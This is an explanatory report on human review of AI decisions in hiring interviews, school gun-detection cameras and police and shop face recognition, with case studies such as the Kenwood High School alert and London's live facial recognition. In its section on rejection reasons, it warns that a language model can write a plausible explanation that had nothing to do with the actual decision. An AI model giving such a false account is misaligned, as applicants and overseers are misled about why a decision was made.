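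It is better to check a flagged candidate's answers than to reject the candidate because of the flag. A recruiter can take ten minutes to ask the candidate to explain or change one of their answers, which is hard for someone who did not understand what they submitted. The employer should also tell candidates what help they may use. If people in the job will use AI every day, the employer may learn more by letting candidates use it and asking them to find the mistakes in its output.

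### Reasons for rejected applicants

A rejected applicant can challenge a decision only if the reason is specific and true. "We chose candidates whose experience was a closer match" could apply to almost any rejection. If the reason is "The interview did not show that you can use React, which the job requires", the applicant might reply that they have used it for years but lost their connection before the question came up.

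The second reason states what the interview did not show, without claiming that the applicant lacks the skill. An employer can provide such reasons if it records the requirement, the evidence and the decision for each applicant at the time. Asking a language model to write an explanation afterwards is risky, because the model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. If a manager overruled the score, the explanation should give the manager's reason.

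When an applicant meets every requirement but loses to someone stronger, the employer should say so instead of inventing a fault. Every rejected applicant needs a way to reach someone who can listen to the recording, correct an error and reopen the case while the job is still vacant.

### Which steps the evidence supports automating

The evidence for automating first interviews is strongest in jobs that attract many applicants and need similar questions each time. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that current voice AI probably suits these jobs best. A senior candidate may need a conversation that can't be fully planned, and may be less willing to talk to a machine.

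Even in high-volume hiring, the savings depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage market such as the Philippines, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, after a setup cost of $10,000. An employer paying the lowest AI price would recover the setup cost after about 8,500 interviews, but one paying the highest never would. In a high-wage market, where a human interview costs about $6.37, the employer would recover it after 2,000 to 3,000 interviews, depending on the AI price.

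AI can also score interview answers, as long as recruiters treat the scores as evidence and can check them against the recording. Avery and colleagues' results support using AI scores to build a shortlist, but not to reject everyone below a threshold without review. A simple formula can then combine the scores with test results.

A person should still make the final choice and be accountable for it. The experiments in the Philippines and at micro1 kept people in charge of hiring decisions, so their good results cannot justify removing people from those decisions. To test whether software could choose as well, an employer can record the software's preferred finalist for each vacancy, hide it from the manager, and compare the performance of hires the software preferred with that of hires it did not.

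## Checking alarms from security cameras

Someone checking a gun alert has a short clip and very little time, whereas a recruiter who doubts an AI's rating can replay the interview the next day. Dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths, and so could sending armed officers to an unarmed person. The check helps only if the people who respond learn its result, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

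### How software finds weapons, intruders and unusual behaviour

Weapon detection uses a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the guns. The network searches video frames for anything that resembles a gun and gives each candidate a score. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends an alert, usually with a still image and a clip.

A gun inside a bag or under a coat does not appear on camera, and even a visible gun may be tiny in the image. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 20 metres of a car park, a 20-centimetre handgun is about 19 pixels long, and the person's hand covers some of those. At that size, a phone can look much like a gun.

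Intrusion is easier to detect because the software only has to recognise a person or vehicle. The security team marks a zone on the camera's picture and sets the hours when nobody should be there. If the zone includes part of the pavement, every passer-by sets off an alert.

Because unusual behaviour has no fixed appearance, one method reduces each person to a moving stick figure, learns how people normally move, and flags improbable movements. Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Interface*, describe a system that also compares neighbouring frames, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alert. On test recordings containing 40 real events, the detector raised 41 alerts, of which 30 were correct and 11 false, and missed 10 events. An alert counted as correct only if its timing closely matched the event's, so some of the 11 false alerts may have been real events with the wrong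 start or end. In a shop with far fewer incidents per hour of video, a larger share of alerts would probably be false.

In this system, a reviewer receives a clip of 5 to 10 seconds and confirms or rejects the alert. A single answer removes the clip from every other reviewer's queue, and the software learns from that answer. This saves time, but a hasty rejection closes the case and trains the software to ignore similar clips.

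Newer products use *vision-language models*, which process images and text together. A security team can describe what it wants to find, such as "someone climbing the fence", without training a separate detector. The model can also describe what it finds, so a reviewer can compare the description with the video. Running a large model on every frame from thousands of cameras is expensive, so a team might use a simpler detector first and have the larger model examine only what it flags. Like a human reviewer, the larger model can remove false alarms but cannot recover anything the detector missed. Its descriptions can also be fluent but wrong. If an object is 19 pixels long, the larger model has no more visual detail to work with than the detector did.

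### What the French evaluation found

A law passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that looked for certain events in security video. An independent committee evaluated the trial. Its report, on the French government website Vie publique, shows that the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Committee's assessment |
|---|---|
| Intrusion, traffic direction and crowd density | Satisfactory overall |
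| Crowd movements | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects and firearms | Uneven |
| Fires starting | Very unsatisfactory |

Good results in detecting intrusions are therefore not evidence that the same product will detect guns reliably. Performance also depended on how well the users and the supplier had calibrated the software. The committee noted that the system did not show what had triggered an alert, which makes checking slower when a camera covers a crowded platform.

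According to the Sénat, France's upper house, the trial covered very few products, each in use only briefly, and the extra police on the streets during the Games made it less informative. The senators concluded that the results justified neither making the system permanent nor abandoning it. They saw grounds for extending the trial, partly because all the users, including the Paris police and the railway company SNCF, welcomed the technology, though users' approval is weaker evidence than a count of false alarms and misses.

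Members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, later discussed running the trial at the 2030 Winter Games. In July 2026, parliament passed a wider security law known as RIPOST, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026). *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical review by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main measures. Political support for the technology has thus grown even though no trial has settled how well it works.

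### Why vendors' figures need checking

A buyer often has only the vendor's figures. Evolv, which makes walk-through weapon scanners rather than camera software, told Louisville Public Media that its "best proof point" was having screened 350 million people in 2022 and detected 176,000 weapons. Those figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed or how many harmless objects they flagged.

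According to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS is poised to spend $17 million on AI weapons detection*, Evolv had also advertised a "fully independent" review of its scanners. IPVM, a firm that tests security products, showed through a records request that Evolv had paid for the review, chosen the scoring criteria and edited 14 drafts. One of the findings Evolv removed was that the scanners detected only 53% of knives. The school district in Utica, New York, stopped using its Evolv scanners after they missed a knife later used in a stabbing at school. The scanners had also twice missed a state trooper's gun.

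Customers' results can be ambiguous too. After schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, installed Evolv scanners, the number of guns found fell from 30 in one school year to three in the next. The scanners found only one of those three. Students may have stopped bringing guns, or staff may have missed more of them.

*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where AI identified six real firearms. To judge that result, another district would need to know how many false alarms the system also raised and how many guns it missed.

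### What people miss when they watch the screens

People watching video without software also miss a great deal. In older British research on control rooms, people detected a target 85% of the time when they watched one monitor, 74% with four, 58% with six and 53% with nine. Mary Green's 1999 guide to school security for the US National Institute of Justice describes experiments at Sandia National Laboratories in which most people's attention fell well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching monitors. That is sooner than the half hour reported in the research Bainbridge cited on displays where little happens.

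Participants in an experiment usually expect a target to appear. A school guard may watch for a whole career without seeing a gun, so these detection rates could be higher than a guard would achieve on the job. But unlike software that looks only for guns, a guard can notice an argument building before anyone draws a weapon.

Constantly watching every camera in a large system is impractical. If one person watched nine cameras, a district with 7,000 would need about 780 people on duty at once. Without software, most of its cameras would go unwatched until something had happened. Even a detector that misses many guns could improve on that, as long as the district can cope with the false alarms.

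### The arithmetic of rare alarms

Suppose each of the 7,000 cameras produces one false gun alarm every 100 days. A shop with one camera could tolerate this, but the district would get 70 false alarms a day, or about 25,550 a year. A reviewer who correctly clears 99% of them would still pass on about 256 a year, roughly five a week. In many years, there may be no real gun among the alarms passed on.

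Reviewers also dismiss some real threats. If the detector catches 98% of visible guns and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, the police are alerted to about 88%. The table compares this with other ways of checking.

| Check before calling the police | Real guns reported, out of 100 | False alarms reported per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 25,550 |
| One reviewer | 88 | 256 |
| One reviewer who also passes on doubtful cases | 96 | 1,278 |
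| Two reviewers who must both confirm | 79 | 3 |

The third row assumes that the more cautious reviewer confirms 98% of real guns but clears only 95% of false alarms. The last row assumes that the two reviewers make independent errors, which is optimistic when a strangely lit object looks like a gun to most people.

Checking 70 alarms a day at 30 seconds each takes only 35 minutes, but somebody has to be ready whenever an alarm arrives. A bigger difficulty is that reviewers easily miss rare targets, so the team needs to insert test clips to learn whether its reviewer really confirms 90% of guns.

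The school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software from Omnilert, whose staff check possible guns before forwarding them to the district. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

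Some of the remaining alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes. The figures also leave out guns that the software never flagged or that Omnilert's staff wrongly dismissed, which makes them a much better measure of the workload than of how well the system protects people.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends after football practice at Kenwood High School when a camera system flagged something in his hand. The times below come from a joint statement by the school district and the police in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*.

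| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the district an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

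According to the students' lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapon, and one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

Omnilert's staff had made the first mistake. A company spokesman told Griffin (2025) that the staff "verified" the image and forwarded it within seconds because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. He said it still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it was not one. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The district's reviewers, who also received a short video, correctly cancelled the alarm within two minutes, but the cancellation did not reach the person who acted on it.

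The Baltimore Banner reports the inspector general's explanation of why the principal was slow to notice that the alert had been cancelled. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

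Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone will miss the cancellation and act on the alert. If each of 15 recipients had a 1% chance of doing so, there would be a 14% chance that at least one of them did.

The recipients' roles were also unclear. According to the joint statement, principals receive alerts for awareness only, and the central safety office decides whether to call the police. But soon after the incident, a district spokeswoman told Griffin that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's police officer. Because the district provided no attendance records, investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended the training it described.

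The message changed as people passed it on. The software had flagged an object and the reviewers had decided it was harmless, but the officers set out to find a person with a weapon. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

The students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts require the police, so a reviewer should not assume such a number is accurate.

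Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, noting that the software detects objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because software can make more errors with one group even if it isn't given people's race or gender. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not determine.

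The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. It had retrained administrators and police partners that November, and school police officers received reminders of the after-hours procedure. In November 2026, the four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert, asking the court to stop the district and police from using the system until they have adequate checks and training.

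Training helps people remember a procedure, but a better design would make the mistake harder to make. Once reviewers cancel an alert, every link to it could open on a full-screen cancellation notice covering the image. A police dispatcher could also call the safety office before officers approach anyone. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, who can then ask a principal to identify a student in a picture. Its security director told Griffin that the district had had no false positives. This is his own count, and it may leave out alerts about toy weapons, since he also described contacting parents about those. Sending alerts only to the security team would still have prevented the failure at Kenwood, because the principal would not have received the alert.

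Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. Matthews reports that a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has established these claims. If the system did miss the handgun, a human reviewer could not have helped, because there was no alert to review.

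### Which responses can start before anyone checks

How much checking an alarm needs depends on the action that follows. Saving the footage, turning a nearby camera towards the scene and calling a reviewer do little harm if the alarm is false, so the software can do all three immediately. It should also save footage from before the alert, since a reviewer may need to see where the object came from.

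Locking doors automatically is riskier. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023), based on a news release, describes a system that can lock doors, send alerts and notify the police automatically. If 70 false alarms a day were spread evenly among Baltimore County's 165 schools, each school would lock its doors about every two or three days. Staff would soon stop taking the lockdowns seriously. A locked door can keep an attacker out, but it can also leave a student outside with one. Automatic locking is easiest to justify for outer doors that people can still open from the inside and that staff can quickly unlock.

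An armed response needs a human check because a mistake can kill someone, but checking takes time. In a study of US active shooter incidents between 2000 and 2013, the FBI could establish the duration of 63. Of these, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two. A two-minute review like the one at Kenwood could therefore last as long as the attack.

Reviewers can check an alert while officers are on the way, so those two minutes need not delay the police, provided the officers know the alert is unconfirmed and have been told not to confront anyone until they hear the result. Officers took six minutes to reach Kenwood after the principal's report. If they had set off at 7:04 and driven for the same time, the cancellation at 7:06 could have turned them back four minutes before they arrived.

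A police force could not send officers to all 70 alarms a day in the invented district. If a first reviewer removed 96% of the false alarms, as Omnilert's staff did with flagged objects, about three a day would remain. That may still be too many, and frequent false calls could make officers slower to respond. A district could have someone on duty check each alarm within seconds, send officers only if that person sees a likely gun, and have a second reviewer examine the video while they travel.

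The officers also need an accurate description. If they are told "a camera flagged a possible gun, and we are checking", they will prepare for a different encounter than if they are told "a suspicious person with a weapon". They should see the image themselves if they can safely, and they still have to judge the scene when they arrive.

Without any check, the police would hear about a real gun perhaps 30 seconds sooner, if one ever appeared, but they would also respond to 70 false alarms every ordinary day. Other evidence changes this tradeoff. If a teacher reports seeing a gun or several people call about shots, the police should go immediately, whatever the reviewer has decided about the video.

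## Checking face matches before someone is stopped or arrested

Anyone with a clear enough video can see that an object is a bag of crisps and not a gun. A face match is harder to check because two people can look too alike to tell apart in a photograph, and face recognition software is very good at finding such people. An officer who compares the two pictures again may repeat the software's mistake.

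### Live alerts and searches of stored images

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and gives two faces a higher similarity score the closer their lists are. Police use it in two ways.

In *live* face recognition, the software raises an alert only when the score between a passer-by and someone on the watchlist passes the threshold. In London, it immediately deletes everyone else's data and blurs their faces on the officers' screens, according to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). After an alert, officers compare the two images. The person is usually still nearby and can answer questions.

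In *retrospective* face recognition, an investigator compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with a database that may hold millions of custody or driving licence photographs. The software typically returns a *candidate list* of the closest faces, whether or not the suspect is in the database. If the suspect is not there, everyone on the list is innocent. The reviewer cannot talk to any of them, and a wrong choice may be discovered only after an arrest.

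The candidates also look alike, because the software picked them for their resemblance to the suspect. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful reviewer. If police trace a man through fingerprints on the till and he also looks like the person on the video, the resemblance is strong evidence, because an innocent man would be very unlikely to share it. But a database of ten million people contains about ten such lookalikes, and a search will tend to put them at the top of the list. A reviewer who sees that one of them resembles the suspect learns very little, because the search selected for that resemblance.

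### How many live alerts are right

The share of live alerts that are correct depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, and the system finds 90% of those on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others.

| Watchlisted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
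| 2 | 1.8 on average | 10 | 15% |

An officer who learned to trust the alerts at the first location would usually be wrong to trust them at the second, even though the software is the same. Alerts would be much more reliable if the system wrongly flagged only one person in 300,000, about the rate London's Metropolitan Police reports. At that rate, 98% of alerts would be correct with 20 watchlisted people present, and 84% with two.

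The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist, because the software compares every passer-by with every entry. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts, but adds hardly any correct ones if the extra people are unlikely to be in the area.

In a facial recognition trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The Metropolitan Police makes about one arrest for every 3,100 faces it scans, a rate that would have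 produced about 160 arrests at the stations. Fewer wanted people may have passed through the stations, the watchlist may have been different, or the software may have missed people, and these totals are not enough to tell which.

### Results from London's streets

The Metropolitan Police's figures are much better, with 962 arrests and ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, the BBC reports. After a court ruling in April 2026, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with over 1,400 people charged or cautioned, and 12 false alerts in the previous year. A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met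 Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that most of the people flagged in the same results were not wanted for arrest. If so, the 962 arrests imply more than 1,900 alerts, and at most about 0.5% of those would have been false. The group's objection is therefore more about whom the police look for than about accuracy. The force's policy allows watchlists to include missing people and people who must obey court orders, as well as suspects.

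Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The police called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. A watchlist with many Black faces would also give the software more chances to match Black passers-by wrongly. According to SW Londoner, the force attributes imbalances in its alerts to deployments in crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas. That could explain the pattern without any fault in the software, but Black Londoners would still face more of the mistaken stops.

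Official tests give mixed results on whether face matching is equally accurate across demographic groups. The Metropolitan Police says that the National Physical Laboratory, which tests measurement technology for the UK government, found its live system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds it uses, typically 0.64 and never below 0.6. That finding does not cover lower thresholds or other software. In December 2025, the laboratory's tests of software for searching the UK's Police National Database showed that, at one setting, it wrongly returned a match for 5.5% of Black subjects and 4.0% of Asian subjects, compared with 0.04% of white subjects. A 2019 US test of 189 algorithms found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white faces. A police force therefore needs results for its own software, threshold and kind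 of search.

The police announced in June 2026 that they would attach dozens of facial recognition cameras to street furniture in central London and monitor them remotely (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). The human rights group Liberty wants the force to pause until Parliament passes a law on the technology. Permanent cameras are due on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Christmas crowds could make wanted people a smaller share of those scanned there, so the Croydon results may not apply.

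### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted that Thompson was the person they wanted, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They held him for almost 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents, according to Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*.

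Comparing the pictures again would have been little use, because brothers often look alike. The documents were better evidence, and the officers had them within minutes. Their check failed because they continued the stop despite the evidence in Thompson's favour.

The police paid Thompson a settlement and revised their policy. He and Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's director, then challenged the new version, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026. According to its *Press Summary* (2026), the policy sets clear limits on both choices, unlike the South Wales Police policy that the Court of Appeal had faulted.

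The ruling does not settle whether the cameras are accurate, fair or worth the loss of privacy. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty, and the judges stressed that the merits of the technology were not their concern. Page examines these limits in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*.

The policy sensibly tells officers not to treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. After an alert, they must first consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false match, and they should make further enquiries. But the policy also expects officers to approach the person in most cases, which makes the conversation the main safeguard. Officers therefore need to know what answer or document is enough for them to let someone go.

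### How well people compare faces

Most people are bad at matching photographs of strangers, and practice at work does not seem to help. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that Australian passport officers did no better than students, and that the officers wrongly accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when the person was standing in front of them.

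Checking a list of candidates is harder still. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed people real passport photographs, each with eight candidates that face recognition software had picked from more than a million images. Participants had up to 18 seconds to find an older photograph of the same person or say there was none.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
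|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who use the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half of the lists did not include the person, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, more than the average passport officer. The older photographs had been taken years earlier, nearly ten on average for adults, which made the task harder, but people also made many mistakes when the person was absent. White and colleagues think the software's choice of lookalikes explains this, because error rates were lower in earlier studies where people chose the candidates.

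Individual officers and examiners scored between 20% and 85%, and their scores were unrelated to how long they had worked there. A police force could therefore gain more by testing applicants for this job than by counting their years of experience. The examiners missed the right person as often as everyone else but picked the wrong person less often, which matters more when a match can lead to an arrest.

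"Super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, can be as accurate as examiners but make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and are biased towards answering "same person", while examiners work slowly and without this bias. Super-recognisers may be useful for finding leads, but their bias makes them a riskier last check before an arrest.

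### How the software's answer changes what people see

Reviewers usually know what the software has decided before they look. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), participants compared pairs of faces, each shown with a label that supposedly came from an algorithm. The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20%, and "unresolved" for the rest. People followed the labels even when told to ignore them. They generally did worse when the label was wrong than when it was unresolved and they had to decide unaided.

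*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment in which 376 volunteers judged how similar two faces were. Seeing an earlier decision about the faces changed their judgements, whether they were told it came from a computer or a person. The effect is therefore not specific to automation, and a second officer who knows that a colleague has confirmed a match is not giving an independent opinion.

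People may rely more on the software when images are poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. Blurred pictures from a shop's camera could have a similar effect, and the software is also more likely to get them wrong.

Information about the candidate can be just as misleading. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a picture of a criminal with three candidates. Each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score in one task and a randomly assigned biographical detail in another. People thought the candidate with the high score, or with a detail that suggested guilt, looked most like the criminal.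 They also most often picked the candidate with the incriminating detail.

A candidate's criminal record or home address may be relevant to the case, but a detective who knows it may think the faces look more alike because of it, and then count it again as evidence. One person should compare the faces without knowing anything else about the candidates, and another should weigh the result with the other evidence.

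Software can also help people match faces, but in a 2023 study by Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock, people using it did worse than the software alone, as in the later experiment on time pressure. In the 2024 follow-up, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the participants who did best with the software tended to be those who were already good without it. Participants also trusted automation more after using the system. The participants were members of the public, and nobody knows whether trained examiners respond the same way.

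Combining a reviewer's judgement with the software's works better when the two are made independently. In a 2018 study led by Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, people and algorithms separately rated 20 difficult pairs of faces. Their scores measured how often they rated a pair showing the same person higher than a pair showing different people. The typical facial examiner scored 0.93, the typical student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. Combining one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The test was small, but the result is another reason to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the software's score.

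Even this method uses only the pictures. It reduces careless errors and bias, but cannot reliably separate a suspect from a near-double.

### Three wrongful arrests in the United States

More than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have involved face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Retrospective searches led to the three cases below, and in each, police could have looked for evidence of where the person was at the time of the crime.

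Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had linked a blurred image from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. The police then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself, and she picked Williams. Her choice repeated the software's comparison rather than adding independent evidence, because she was comparing the same video with a man the software had selected for his resemblance to the thief.

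The detective could have caught the error before arranging that line-up by asking where Williams had been. Williams later found a video he had posted while driving home from work that evening. Police held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or put a person in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

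In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a detective relied on a face match to identify him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to his complaint, the department's own policy treated a match only as a lead. Before the arrest, when the match was the only evidence, the detective should have checked whether Osorio had been at the bank.

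In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The court has yet to decide whether the detective is liable.

In the third case, US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. She alleges in her complaint that police treated the face recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey,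 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

If that is right, the detective was best placed to stop the error, by checking whether a woman in Tennessee had been in North Dakota at the time. Phone, bank or travel records might have shown where she was. Officers who make an arrest for another police force do not normally re-examine its evidence, so involving more people after the detective gave her little protection.

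### Face recognition in shops

Shops use watchlists to spot suspected thieves, but their staff have less training than police and fewer ways to confirm someone's identity. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed customers, searched them, publicly accused them or called the police. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

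According to the FTC, Rite Aid added poor-quality images to its watchlist, did not test the software's accuracy, and did not properly train the staff who acted on alerts. False matches were more likely in areas with many Black or Asian residents. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

The chain also had no good way to learn from its mistakes, because it did not track how often alerts were false. An employee who asked a customer to leave would rarely find out it was the wrong person. The customer might know, but had no reason to suspect a facial recognition alert, since Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system.

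A later trial in New Zealand had stronger safeguards. The supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island tested face recognition in 25 stores in 2024, and required two trained employees to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported in 2025 that the software had made nearly 226 million scans and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. About three in ten alerts were false or too doubtful to confirm. Human review filtered out many errors, but the count does not show how many of the confirmed matches were wrong.

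Shop staff can get independent evidence by watching what the customer does. A match only suggests that the customer may have stolen something in the past. If they pay for what they pick up, staff don't need to know whether the match was right. If the shop wants to enforce a ban, a manager can politely ask the person's name and should accept a reasonable answer, because a wrongly accused customer has no duty to prove anything to a shop.

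### What counts as a check

A useful check draws on evidence that would probably be different if the software had found the wrong person. Suppose a search produces ten people who look equally like a suspect, and one of them is guilty. A reviewer who studies the pictures again can't choose between them, so each still has a 10% chance of being the culprit. Then suppose phone records place one of them near the scene. If the culprit's phone was certainly there, and an innocent candidate's phone had a 1% chance of being there, that person's chance of being the culprit rises to about 92%. If the records instead reliably place that person in another state at the time, the police can rule them out.

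A second reviewer can catch careless mistakes, and EU law requires two people to verify certain biometric matches. But the same lookalike may fool both reviewers, as well as a witness who picks the candidate from a line-up. A criminal record is also weak support for a match if the database consists of custody photographs, because everyone in it has been arrested.

The checks police can make depend on how the match arose. After a live alert, officers can ask for a name and an identity document, look for a scar or tattoo listed in the wanted person's file, and call someone who knows the case. After a retrospective search, a detective has time to find out where the candidate was at the time of the crime, compare their height and build with other footage, and look for fingerprints, purchases or messages that connect them to it.

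The detective should record this evidence separately from the face match and tell the judge who considers the arrest warrant that the name came from a face recognition search. A supervisor can then set the match aside and read the remaining evidence. If nothing else connects the candidate to the crime, the police have a lead to investigate but no grounds for an arrest.

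## What laws and AI developers' rules require of human review

Many of the checks described so far are good practice but not required by law. The European Union has rules for both hiring software and face recognition, while in the United States the requirements depend on the state or city. Under EU law, the company that develops an AI system is its *provider*, and an organisation that uses one is a *deployer*. Most employers, shops and police forces are deployers.

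### When a person must review a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if no applicant objects.

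The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In their 2018 guidelines, European regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. Employers who rely on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants put their case to a person and contest the result.

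*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, weakens the argument that Article 22 does not apply to an employer when a recruiter makes the final choice. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank decided whether to lend, but a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by calling the score mere preparation.

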